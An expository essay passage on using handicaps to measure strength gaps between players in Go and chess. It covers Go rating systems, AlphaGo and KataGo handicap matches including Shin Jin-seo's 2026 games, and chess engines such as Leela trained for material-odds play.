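The model fits the closest opponent very well, giving a gap of 1.9 points and a $\sigma$ of 3.0. It fits the weakest opponent badly, because that network's win rate rose slowly at first and then jumped between 6 and 8 points. The line gives a gap of 6.2 points for this opponent, and interpolating between the last two results gives 6.5. These estimates are close even though the curve has the wrong shape, because the games included handicaps on both sides of the threshold.

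Extrapolating from one side would be riskier because, as other participants in the thread pointed out, errors in Go don't follow a neat distribution. In one of moha's games, both players overlooked the same weakness in a large group for five to ten moves, and KataGo scored each of those moves as a loss of about 60 points. Errors like these aren't independent, and they make extreme results more common than the model predicts.

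The evaluator can keep most games near the threshold by adjusting the handicap after each result. In 2017, pookpooi suggested a ten-game match of this kind for AlphaGo in the forum thread *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*. A player who lost a game would receive another stone in the next.

### Ranks, ratings and the Elo value of a stone

Amateur Go ranks are an everyday version of the threshold handicap. They run from about 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. Each rank of difference is meant to equal one handicap stone. HermanHiddema, a Dutch 4 dan, explains in *Revised European go ratings* that ranks measure how many stones one player needs against another, while ratings measure how likely a player is to win. Rating systems have to convert between the two.

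The European system sets one rank equal to 100 rating points. Before it calculates the expected score, it adds $100(n - 0.5)$ points to the rating of a player who receives $n$ stones, so two stones count as one and a half ranks (jlt and gennan, *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*). The American rating program, Waldron's *BayRate* (2010), counts two stones as two full ranks if White gets no komi. It also assumes that results have the same standard deviation, 1.04 ranks, at every level, so beginners and experts alike should win $\Phi(1/1.04)$, or 83%, of even games against players one rank weaker.

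European results contradict this. The thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* includes statistics for tournament games played without a handicap from 2003 to 2018. The last two columns below are calculated from the win rates, assuming one rank equals 14 points.

| Weaker player's rank | Wins against an opponent one rank higher | Implied $\sigma$ | Elo points per rank |
|---|---|---|---|
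| 6 kyu | 44.2% | 96 points | 40 |
| 1 dan | 36.4% | 40 | 97 |
| 3 dan | 33.8% | 33 | 117 |
| 6 dan | 21.8% | 18 | 222 |

The Elo value of a stone grows with strength because stronger players make fewer and smaller mistakes, so their results vary less. Labelle (2016) argues in *Elo Win Probability Calculator* that the American system's constant value of about 270 Elo points per stone is far too high for weak players. Labelle gets about 300 for professionals by extrapolating from the effect of one point of komi. In a later part of *Strength as error distribution*, gennan calculates about 430 for KataGo from the drop in its estimate of Black's chances, from 44% to 6.2%, when Black passes on the first move. Between perfect players the value would be infinite, since a single extra point would always decide the game.

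A 300-point Elo lead can correspond to a handicap of seven stones between average club players but less than one stone between programs, so evaluators need to know the players' level before they convert ratings into handicaps.

The values of $\sigma$ in the table are probably too high, because they include errors in the players' ranks as well as variation in their play. Mori (2016), in *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game*, avoided this problem using 895,050 games from the Go server KGS. White won more often in games with larger handicaps, but the handicap alone didn't cause this, because players choose large handicaps when the gap in strength is large. Mori instead compared opponents just above and just below the boundary between two ranks, who are almost equally strong but receive different handicaps.

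At these boundaries, one more step of handicap typically lowered White's chance of winning by about 30 percentage points. If a step is worth 14 points on the board, this implies a $\sigma$ of about 18 for players who are otherwise evenly matched. In theory, removing komi should have about half the effect of adding a stone, but Mori estimated its effect at 25 to 30 percentage points, compared with 30 to 45 for the second stone and 20 to 30 for the third.

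Results from another server do show the effect of the half move missing from traditional handicaps. OGS's *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis* (2020) reports that Black won 49.2% of even games on the full-size board, but only 43.9%, 43.9% and 45.0% with handicaps of one, two and three stones. A player two ranks weaker needs 28 points, but a traditional handicap gives only 21.

Handicaps also help servers rank people who never lose. KGS's *Rating System Math* explains that the most probable rank for a player with no losses is infinite. AlphaGo's clean sweeps present the same problem. The server marks a rank as uncertain until the player has won and lost games, usually two or three, with handicaps that make them close.

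### Three stones between versions of AlphaGo

DeepMind used handicaps to compare its own programs. The day after Ke Jie's half-point defeat in May 2017, David Silver said in Wuzhen that the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui could give four stones to the best earlier programs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone. The version that beat Lee Sedol could give the Fan Hui version three stones, and Master was another three stones stronger. Okun reported these figures for the American Go Association.

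The handicaps were of different kinds, so these figures can't simply be added to make Master ten stones stronger than Zen. According to pookpooi, White kept a komi of 7.5 in the four-stone games, which leaves a handicap of 44 points on KataGo's scale, or about three moves. pookpooi understood that the later three-stone games had no komi, in which case each three-stone handicap was worth 35 points, or two and a half moves. The total is then 114 points, or between eight and nine stones.

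The published Elo ratings of the Lee Sedol version and Master differ by 1,119 points, so one move was worth nearly 450 points. This is close to gennan's figure for KataGo and much higher than any value in the European data.

Silver warned that these stones do not necessarily convert into handicaps against humans. One reason is the self-play bias that also affects AlphaGo's ratings. Another may be slack play, as professionals at the event suggested that a version that receives three stones may give its opponent many chances to catch up.

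The weaker version makes this worse by estimating its winning chances as if its opponent were no stronger than itself. Suppose Master is 35 points better over a whole game and will gain half of that in the second half. The Lee Sedol version leads by 20 points at the midpoint, and the rest of the game has a standard deviation of 5. As in the earlier example, carelessly giving up 5 points hardly changes its estimate. But because Master is likely to gain 17.5 points in the second half, giving up those 5 points lowers the weaker version's true chance of winning from 69% to 31%.

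### When the measured gap is too large or too small

Slack play inflates the measured gap when the side that receives the handicap gives some of it back. If this side gives back a share $g$ of its starting lead, the handicap needed for even results rises from $D$ to

$$H^{*} = \frac{D}{1-g}.$$

With a true gap of 25 points and $g = 0.3$, the threshold is 35.7 points. The evaluator would conclude that the stronger program can give three stones, but two stones and a few points of komi would be enough against an opponent who kept the lead.

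A human who receives stones doesn't give points away for nothing as AlphaGo does, although people also give up some points to simplify a game they are winning. If the professionals' explanation is right, Master could give fewer than three stones to a human who was exactly as strong as the Lee Sedol version in even games.

An opposite bias arises when the program gives the handicap, because a program may play worse than it would in an even game when its estimated chance of winning is close to zero. One participant in the *AlphaZero paper* thread says that Leela Zero crushed the professional known as Haylee in an even game and again at two stones, so convincingly that she seemed likely to lose at three as well, but that at three stones Leela Zero went "silly" and she won easily. The threshold in such a match is the handicap at which the program's play collapses, which may be lower than the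 true gap.

In handicap games between two versions of AlphaGo, the weaker version may waste its lead, and the stronger one may also play badly because it is behind. The result alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, found that training can change handicap results a great deal with little effect on strength in even games. Posting as lightvector in *Strength as error distribution*, Wu wrote that special training for unequal games gained KataGo about 250 Elo points in handicap games. Similar training for receiving stones raised its win rate from 25% to 75% in some matches. Wu estimated that the result between two programs at three stones could shift by 400 to 700 Elo points, depending on which had been trained to play for points and with handicaps. At 430 Elo points a stone, that is about one to one and a half stones.

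## How many stones ahead of the best professional are today's Go programs?

Before AlphaGo, the best professionals had nobody stronger to take a handicap from, so they could only guess how many stones they would need against a perfect player, whom they called God. In the forum thread *Code Name* (xela, 2026), RobertJasiek remembered professionals claiming that they would always beat God with three stones, or perhaps four. Another poster, pajaro, thought it was Go Seigen who said that the result would be uncertain with two stones, that he was quite sure he would win with three, and that he would bet his life on the game with four. Both wrote from memory and gave no source, so the saying may have changed in the retelling.

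Two, three and four stones are worth about 21, 35 and 49 points. If Go Seigen really was unsure who would win at two stones, he believed he lost only about 21 points a game compared with perfect play. The guess also depends on God's goal. White loses a handicap game if Black plays perfectly, so no White move can make the result worse. A player who cares only about winning or losing could therefore choose White's moves at random and still count as perfect. The professionals must have imagined an opponent who fights for every point, or who knows which problems humans fail to solve.

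A formula from gennan (2021), in *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero*, implies a larger distance. It converts European ratings $R$, on which one rank is 100 points, into Elo ratings:

$$\text{Elo} = 10500 - 7\cdot\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\ln(3300 - R).$$

The Elo rating grows without limit as $R$ approaches 3,300, as it should near perfect play, where a single point decides every game. gennan puts Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, at about 3,000, which is three ranks, or about 42 points a game, below 3,300. But gennan fitted the formula to European tournaments, whose strongest players are rated about 2,800, so the formula is an extrapolation from there to 3,300.

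### Fast games against FineArt

The largest body of evidence comes from FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent. It plays on the Fox Go server, where any professional can challenge it with two handicap stones and a minute for each move. Nate Morse told Lantz that FineArt wins about 90% of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. Onishi Ryuhei, a strong professional but not one of the world's best, had a similar record. He played about 200 such games and won around 10% of them, according to a participant in *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero*.

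Converting this into points requires Black's starting lead. KataGo estimates that two stones without komi are worth 21.5 points under Chinese rules, which Onishi's games used. Morse gives 18 or 19 points for the same handicap, and Korean broadcasts of Shin's games showed him starting 18.5 points ahead. The difference may come from the rules. In theory two stones are worth three times fair komi, which is probably about a point lower under Korean rules. White also received half a point in Shin's games.

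The threshold model also needs $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the difference between the two players' errors. Labelle's estimate of 300 Elo points per stone between professionals implies a $\sigma$ of 13.6 points, and gennan's 430 for KataGo against itself implies 9.9. In a game between a professional and KataGo, each side contributes half of its own variance:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{13.6^2 + 9.9^2}{2}} = 11.9.$$

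A player who wins 10% of games is 1.28 standard deviations short of the threshold, so the gap is $D = H + 1.28\sigma$. The values of $H$ and $\sigma$ are both rough, but 12 stones is a reasonable value for $D$.

| $\sigma$ | Gap if Black starts 18.5 points ahead | Gap if Black starts 21.5 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 29 points | 32 points |
| 12 | 34 | 37 |
| 18 | 42 | 45 |

Two hundred games are enough to estimate the win rate well, so most of the uncertainty comes from $\sigma$, which can be checked against the winning margins. Morse says that people who beat FineArt usually win by half a point or a point and a half, and by three and a half at most. With a gap of 34 points and a $\sigma$ of 12, more than half of the wins should be by more than three and a half points. One explanation is that $\sigma$ is much smaller than 12. If it were 5, the gap would be only 25 points. The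 other is that professionals who are ahead of FineArt give up points to keep the game simple, so they win by less than they could have. The second explanation is more likely, because Shin did this against KataGo, but the margins alone don't rule out the first.

### Games at three, four and five stones

There is little evidence at larger handicaps. Based on a series of handicap games that the professional Nakane played against KataGo in 2024, xela expected a fair handicap for professionals to be three or four stones. In December 2019, Lee Sedol won the first game of a match against the Korean program HanDol with a handicap, and lost the second. Smith (2019), in *Human vs AI handicap go*, points out that HanDol received komi, so Lee's advantage was smaller than the handicap alone would have given him.

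An event in April 2026 called "Code Name: BlueSpot" came closer to a proper measurement. The organisers planned to adjust the handicap after every game and offered the professionals money for winning. The results come from a forum thread, *Anyone else looking forward to this?* (2026). The professionals lost two games with five stones and won one with four. A game with three stones ended when a player ran out of time, perhaps because of a technical fault.

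These results don't fit the estimate from FineArt. Five stones are worth about 63 points, so if the gap is 34 points and $\sigma$ is 12, a professional should lose fewer than one five-stone game in a hundred, and two in a row about once in 16,000 attempts. One forum participant blamed the professionals, who in one game made several mistakes typical of amateurs. According to another post, the program seemed to choose trick moves over good ones, as if its developers had trained it on human games. This might work against professionals who rarely play handicap games, but those who have practised them, for example against FineArt, know to play solidly and keep every group safe. If that is right, a program that plays for its opponent's mistakes can give a larger handicap than one that plays the soundest moves, and the number of stones depends on the program's style as well as its strength.

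### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The most serious test took place in Seoul in July 2026, ten years after Lee Sedol's match. Shin played three games against KataGo with two handicap stones, a handicap he chose himself. In *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, 이 (2026) quotes him as saying that beating AI in an even game is now impossible, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two seemed worth trying. He received 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, plus a car if he won at least two, so he had good reason to prepare.

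Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that the program had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news summary. These are consumer cards from 2020, with far less computing power than a large company could have supplied.

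| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | nearly 300 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

KataGo's first move of game 1, which counts as move 3 after Shin's two handicap stones, was a strange approach to a corner from three spaces away. According to Morse's account of an interview with Shin, the move upset Shin, who took it as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He defended too much, came under pressure, then overcorrected and started the fight that lost him the game. 이 (2026) reports in *'세계 최강' 신진서, 두 점 깔고도 넘지 못한 벽…AI 바둑 카타고에 불계패* that the computer had estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start.

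For game 2 Shin used a plan he had worked on for more than a month, according to 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*. He steered the opening into a very long standard sequence that fills much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. In game 3 he avoided fights. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a quiet contest over territory until move 80, when Shin attacked and turned the resulting strength in the centre into points. Shin told 김 (2026) the next day, in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, that he had felt sure of winning before move 100. He did not think he had beaten AI, and he thought games without a handicap were still too hard for any human.

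### A player who thought he was losing at 89%

Shin told reporters after game 2 that at one point in the middle of the game he had believed he was losing. DoNews reports that the computer's estimate of his chances never fell below 89%. KataGo's estimates, like AlphaGo's, assume equal players, so 89% is the chance that another KataGo would have won from Shin's position. The figure therefore doesn't show that Shin misjudged his position the way commentators misjudged positions in Lee's games.

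Suppose that Shin led by 6 points then and that the rest of the game had a standard deviation of 5. A second KataGo in his place would have won 88% of the time. If Shin could expect to lose 5 more points than KataGo over the remaining moves, his own chance was only $\Phi(1/5)$, or 58%. At 58%, a player who has just come through a hard fight against a stronger opponent and expects another has good reason to worry. The 99% at the start of each game needs the same correction. If it had been Shin's real chance of winning, he would have had only a 1% chance of losing game 1.

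### KataGo's handicap setting

KataGo has a setting for games between unequal players, called playout doubling advantage. During training, one copy of the program searches with more playouts than the other, for example 800 against 50, and learns which moves work against an opponent that searches less. When an operator turns the setting on for a handicap game, KataGo chooses moves as though its opponent had fewer playouts. It will then try an aggressive move that an equal opponent could refute but a weaker one probably can't.

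Without the setting, KataGo searches as though Shin were another KataGo. In that search he refutes every trick, so there is little reason to play one. KataGo instead plays solid moves that lose as few points as possible. This is a poor way to overcome an 18.5-point deficit against a human, because it does little to induce mistakes.

Whether KataGo's handicap mode was on in July affects the estimate, but the evidence is indirect. The organisers' published match conditions, as reported in the Korean press, cover the time limits, the prizes and the number of stones but not this setting. Morse told Lantz that the match's sponsors were considering a stronger configuration for next year, with the handicap mode on and KataGo free to think during its opponent's turn, which implies that both were off this year. Morse also found KataGo less aggressive than it should be in a handicap game. However,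 the third move of game 1 looked to him like a typical product of the handicap mode, and he considers it extremely unlikely that KataGo would choose it with the mode off. The mode was therefore probably off, at least in games 2 and 3, but only a statement from the organisers or the program's log files could settle the question.

David Wu's training for unequal games could have a large effect. KataGo gained 250 Elo points from it, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 81%. That is equivalent to gaining 0.87 standard deviations, or about 10 points on the board if $\sigma$ is 12. The effect may be smaller or larger against humans, since they don't make mistakes in the same positions as KataGo with 50 playouts.

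The ban on thinking during Shin's turn also weakened the program. Game 2 lasted about four hours and fifty minutes, and KataGo's own moves took at most fifty minutes of that. Using the other four hours would have given it almost six times as long per move. The KataGo developers estimate that each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 Elo points, so the extra time would add up to 650 points. The real gain would be much smaller, because the program would spend much of the time on replies that Shin never played and gains measured between programs tend to be smaller against people.

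### Why subtracting the margins fails

Shin began game 2 with a lead of 18.5 points and won by 4.5, so he lost 14 points to KataGo during the game. In game 3 he lost 7. Morse pointed out that, taken at face value, the second figure would mean Shin could have held KataGo to a close game with no handicap beyond the first move, since komi is worth about 7 points. Morse rejected this conclusion as absurd.

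The calculation is biased in both directions. Shin told 김 that he had been willing to take a small loss once the territories looked settled, which fits Morse's view that Shin gave up some of those 7 points on purpose. Like AlphaGo's slack moves, points given up this way make a player look weaker than he is. In the other direction, KataGo took no gambles even though it was losing. A human professional who is far behind starts complicated fights, most of which fail and make the defeat heavier, but some of which turn the game around. A program that doesn't gamble loses by a modest margin, and we can't tell how many points its opponent would have lost under pressure.

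A more basic problem is that only the games Shin won have a score. A player who starts 18.5 points ahead and wins has lost fewer than 18.5 points during play, so the average over won games is always below the handicap, even if the true gap is twice as large. The table shows how far below under the threshold model, assuming a $\sigma$ of 12.

| True gap | Shin's chance of winning with two stones | Average points lost in the games he wins | Chance of at least two wins in three | Chance of winning an even game |
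|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 68% | 7 | 75% | 14% |
| 23 | 35% | 10 | 29% | 3% |
| 34 | 10% | 13 | 3% | 0.2% |

Shin's average was 10.5 points, which is closest to the middle row. But the third column rises by only 6 points while the true gap rises by 21, and an average of two games has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so it can hardly distinguish between the rows.

### What two wins in three can tell us

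Wins and losses avoid these problems, since Shin needed to win and was free to spend points on doing so. Two wins in three games correspond to a win rate of 67%, with a 95% interval from 9.4% to 99.2%. The lower limit is the win rate at which a player would win at least two games in three only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which a player would lose at least one game in three equally rarely. The model turns these rates into gaps:

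$$18.5 - 12 \times 0.43 = 13.3, \qquad 18.5 + 12 \times 1.31 = 34.3, \qquad 18.5 - 12 \times 2.39 = -10.2.$$

The best single estimate of the gap is therefore 13 points, and the interval runs from −10 to 34. A negative gap would mean that Shin is stronger than KataGo, which nobody believes, so the negative values can be ignored, although the match itself provides no evidence against them. The top of the interval, 34 points, matches the figure from FineArt's record. If the gap were that large, a result as good as Shin's would happen about once in 37 matches.

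Luck can't be ruled out, and the result surprised people who followed the match. Yonhap, the Korean news agency, wrote that most insiders had thought a single win would be a success. The newspaper Chosun Ilbo noted that KataGo's earlier results against professionals at two stones had been overwhelming, so the difference can't be explained simply by FineArt being strong and KataGo weak. There are also reasons to expect Shin to do better than the professionals on Fox.

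He had much more time. One professional, mentioned earlier in the discussion of Master's online games, thinks people play 4 or 5 points worse in quick games. That alone would reduce the gap from 34 points to about 29.

Shin is also better than most of FineArt's opponents, but estimates of how much better differ. gennan puts him a full rank, or about 14 points, above the professional ranked roughly 250th in the world. Morse's account suggests a smaller difference, because FineArt's win rate falls only slightly below 90% against the very best players. If it falls to 85%, the gap between FineArt and those players is 31 points, compared with 34 for the rest. With both corrections, the estimated gap is about 26 points, and Shin would win at least two of three games in about one match in six.

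Preparation probably helped too, though it is hard to measure how much. Anyone can download KataGo, so Shin could spend a month testing openings on the program he was going to face, which he could not have done with AlphaGo. According to Morse, Shin won without the ring-capturing trick or anything like it, but knowing which long sequences KataGo will follow is a milder version of the same advantage. Onishi had a similar chance to learn how FineArt plays over 200 games and still won only a tenth of them.

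However, according to a participant in *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, analyses from May 2024 showed that KataGo had overtaken FineArt, which had not improved for years, and KataGo has improved for two more years since. On equal hardware and with equal settings, KataGo should therefore be able to give professionals a larger handicap than FineArt can. The settings in July were unlike any that professionals usually face in practice, which may be the main reason the two records disagree.

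### An estimate

For KataGo as the organisers set it up, a gap in the low twenties of points fits the evidence best. It lies between the 13 points from the match and the 26 from FineArt's corrected record, and it makes Shin's two wins only mildly lucky. Values from about 13 to 34 points remain plausible. In the match, two stones were worth 18.5 points to Shin and three would have been worth about 31, so the threshold handicap is probably between two and three stones. Shin's own choice before the first game also implied this.

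With its handicap setting on, KataGo might gain another 10 points, which would bring the threshold to about three stones. More hardware and thinking time could push it higher. xela's expectation of three or four stones is reasonable for a program set up to give handicaps as well as it can. A win for the professionals at four stones in the BlueSpot event is consistent with that expectation, but the professionals' defeats at five stones are not, unless those players performed far below their usual strength.

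The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year against whoever is then the world's top player. After this year's result, Morse said they could keep two stones but switch on the handicap mode and thinking in the opponent's time, or play without komi and leave both settings off. An evaluator would learn more from the first option. If the gap is 23 points, a player with no handicap except komi would win only about one game in twelve, so another clean sweep by a program would add little. But three games give a standard error of nearly 9 points, and if the organisers change the settings and the handicap in the same year, nobody will be able to say which of them changed the result. A hundred games at fixed settings would reduce the error to 1.5 points, but would take a top professional several months.

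### How far is KataGo from perfect play?

The gap between Shin and KataGo is only part of the distance to perfect play that the old saying described. Morse believes that KataGo is within one full stone, or 14 points, of perfect play, and suspects that even komi would be enough to close the gap. His main reason is that when KataGo plays itself or other leading programs, the winner barely wins, and most mistakes lose only tenths of a point.

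Close games between equals are weak evidence of this, because two copies of one program finish close together however many points they both lose. The small size of KataGo's mistakes also proves little, because they are measured with KataGo's own evaluations. Morse accepts that KataGo misjudges many kinds of position, and says that Shin sometimes rejects its recommendation as an error in his commentaries. The lack of large swings does support Morse. If KataGo often lost 5 or 10 points at a time, a later move would usually expose the mistake, and games between copies would vary more than they do.

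If Morse is right, Shin is between about 23 and 37 points from perfect play, which covers most of the range between two and three stones. gennan's formula gives 42. A perfect player would make no errors, so all the variation would come from Shin, with a $\sigma$ of about 10. Shin would then win between 5% and 42% of games with two stones, between 42% and 88% with three, and between 88% and 99% with four. Go Seigen, if the words are his, was too confident about three stones unless the gap is near the bottom of this range. He would probably have survived the bet with four, though Morse considers Shin stronger, and even Shin could have as much as a one in eight chance of losing.

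## What do games at material odds show about chess engines?

In an odds game, the stronger side takes a handicap by starting without a pawn, a knight, a rook or even the queen. Nineteenth-century masters graded amateurs by the odds they needed, so an amateur might be called a "rook player" much as someone today is called a 1600 player. Odds later went out of fashion among humans, but they are now the main way to compare engines with grandmasters. Marcogio9 (2024) notes in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that matches between humans and engines at even material have been too one-sided to be interesting for more than 20 years. If a grandmaster would lose every match at even material but scores half the points with an extra knight, then a knight is the threshold handicap.

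The smallest common material handicap is the f-pawn, in front of the king's bishop, because removing it gives the other pieces the least extra freedom. In "pawn and move", the engine plays Black without that pawn, so the weaker side also moves first. Material handicaps increase in much coarser steps than komi in Go. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster and Komodo developer, estimates what each piece is worth in the starting position. If the f-pawn counts as 1, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook slightly more than 4 and a queen 8. The usual values of 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen apply to endgames. At the start, the rook is shut in a corner and does little.

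### What a piece is worth in Elo

The Elo value of a handicap is the rating lead it cancels. *Chess*, a forum thread about handicaps and ratings, gives estimates based on matches between grandmasters and an engine. Kaufman published his own estimates in 2024 for rapid games in which Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900, gives the odds.

| Handicap | Engine gives it to a grandmaster | Carlsen gives it to a weaker player |
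|---|---|---|
| Pawn and move | 450 | 400 |
| Pawn and two moves | 600 | 500 |
| Knight | 1,100 | 700 |
| Rook | 1,400 | 900 |
| Queen | 2,000 | 1,500 (the opponent also moves first) |

The two columns differ mostly because the players who receive the odds differ in strength. Carlsen's opponent at knight odds is a 2200 player, who is more likely than a grandmaster to lose the extra knight. Kaufman described this pattern in 2008, writing that a knight was worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), but only 600 to an 1800 player and 300 to an 1100 player. For an average eight-year-old, he wrote, it might be worth 50.

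The time limit also matters, because extra time helps the side with more material avoid blunders. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, the program's results at knight odds in early 2024 corresponded to a rating of about 2630 in rapid games and 2700 in blitz, where players have a few minutes each. In bullet games, where each player had one minute plus a second per move, it won 178, drew two and lost none.

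### From Komodo to Leela

Standard engines did well at small odds. In 2016 Komodo beat the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 2.5–1.5 while giving handicaps such as a pawn, but it later lost 5–1 to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon when it gave knight odds. Before the Smerdon match, Kaufman (2020), in *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match*, calculated that the engine would start about 3.5 pawns behind and thought it would need a major breakthrough to win such a match. But Doggers, in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, quotes Smerdon's estimate that 75% of predictions favoured the computer.

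The table shows the main results since then. A time limit of 15+10 means 15 minutes for the game plus 10 seconds per move. Leela is Leela Chess Zero, and an "odds network" is a version its developers trained for odds games.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Odds | Time limit | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Komodo | Smerdon | Knight | 15+10 | 1–5 |
| 2021–2022 | Komodo Dragon | Three grandmasters | Knight | 15+10 | 7–14 |
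| March 2024 | Leela, ordinary network | David Navara | Knight | 3+1 to 5+3 | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Leela, odds network | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Leela, odds network | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Leela, odds network | Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| 2025 | Leela, odds network | Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Leela, odds network | Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | drawn |
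| November 2025 | Leela, odds network | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Leela, odds network | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did. Nakamura lost the rook match even though he moved first in eight of the 14 games.

The Jerusalem event is the best test at a slow time limit, because the players competed for prize money and the organisers ruled out cheating. Leela played at blitz speed on Kaufman's home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, and its results corresponded to a rating of 2321. With the same handicap, it had performed nearly 600 points better, at 2909, in 3+2 blitz against some of the world's top 50 players. Kaufman graded the humans' moves with Stockfish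 and found that nobody who scored below 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure had won, and some players had lost with 90 to 92%. He estimates that in slow games Leela would be an even match for a 2400 player at rook odds and a 2600 player at knight odds.

In queen-for-knight games, Leela gives up its queen and the opponent gives up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more than half the points in 30 consecutive games at these odds. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at 3+1, and only Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, met this target. Xiong had a losing score on the first day and said that earlier practice against the queen-odds program had helped. The threshold for beating Leela at these odds therefore also depends on how well the human knows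 the program.

### Why an ordinary engine plays badly a piece down

A standard engine chooses moves as though its opponent will find the best replies. If it starts a knight down, it evaluates every line as losing and has little basis for choosing a complicated position over trading pieces into a hopeless endgame. The complicated position offers far better chances against a human. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping the tension, even if that means losing a couple more pawns.

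Contempt is a setting that makes an engine treat its opponent as weaker, so simplifications and draws become less attractive. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes Leela's version, in which the operator enters a rating difference and the program adjusts its estimated chances of winning, drawing and losing to match. The setting doesn't change the policy, which still suggests the moves a strong engine would consider for either side.

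Contempt helped Leela, but it didn't make up for the missing knight against the best players. Leela used it in the match it lost to Navara. Komodo also had a version of contempt, and Kaufman planned to set it between 100 and 250 for the Smerdon match.

The ordinary networks also misjudged positions with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that they seemed to evaluate positions as if missing bishops were still on the board, and so gave too little weight to the pawn weaknesses that arose without them. The developers had got reasonable play without a rook and a knight but poor play without a bishop, so the number of missing pieces was not the only problem.

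### Training against a fallible opponent

The odds networks address both problems. The developers take a strong existing network and have it play 100,000 to 500,000 games, without one of its pieces, against a network that imitates humans. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the first such opponents included Maia, a network trained on human games. The two sides never switch colours. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the games, explains in the same thread that the network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. During its search, it can look for moves whose refutation a human is likely to miss.

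This resembles the attack on KataGo, in which a program learned to beat a fixed opponent, but here the opponent is an imitation of a human.

A long search can undo some of this training. The more positions the program examines, the more often it finds the correct reply to its own trap, and it then rejects the trap. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes a remedy that the Leela developers adopted in February 2025. For the program's own moves, the search works as usual. For each opponent position, it works as usual only until it has made a set number of visits, $N_{\text{scl}}$. After that, it keeps choosing each reply $a$ with the fixed probability

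$$P(a) = \frac{N_{\text{scl}}(a)}{N_{\text{scl}}},$$

where $N_{\text{scl}}(a)$ is the number of those early visits that went to $a$. The simulated opponent continues to make the mistakes of a shallow search, while the program goes on improving its own play.

Suppose that Leela can set a trap. The natural reply loses a piece and gives Leela an expected score of 0.9. The correct reply, which is hard to find, gives it 0.1. If 30 of the first 40 visits go to the natural reply, the trap's value under search-contempt is

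$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

An ordinary search would soon send nearly all further visits to the correct reply, so the trap's value would fall towards 0.1. If a quiet move is worth 0.2, the ordinary search plays it, while the modified search sets the trap.

A reference engine that assumed perfect replies would grade the trap as an error. Joshi gives an example from an even game between two copies of the modified program, with $N_{\text{scl}}$ set to 5. In a balanced position, the program chose a move that led to an evaluation of −0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1, because the network at first wrongly evaluated the resulting position as roughly equal. An intrinsic performance rating would therefore penalise some of the moves that make an odds program effective against humans.

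### Does the training make the difference?

Joshi tested the two kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent, with a limit on the number of positions, or nodes, that the program searched for each move.

| Nodes per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, the program won less often when it searched 20,000 nodes than when it searched 800, but with search-contempt it kept improving. This is the clearest evidence that a program can play better in the ordinary sense and do worse at odds, because the columns differ only in how the search treats the opponent. The opponent in this test was fixed, though, so the exact percentages may not hold against people. Joshi puts the gain against humans online at about 150 Elo points.

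The matches against grandmasters support the same conclusion. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares Navara with Liang, who had almost the same rating. Lenderman played at the same time limit as Komodo Dragon's opponents.

| Comparison at knight odds | Standard network or engine | Odds network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara and Liang, 3+2 games only | 25% of 6 games | 80% of 10 games | about 430 Elo |
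| Dragon's opponents and Lenderman, 15+10 | 33% of 21 games | 83% of 18 games | about 400 Elo |

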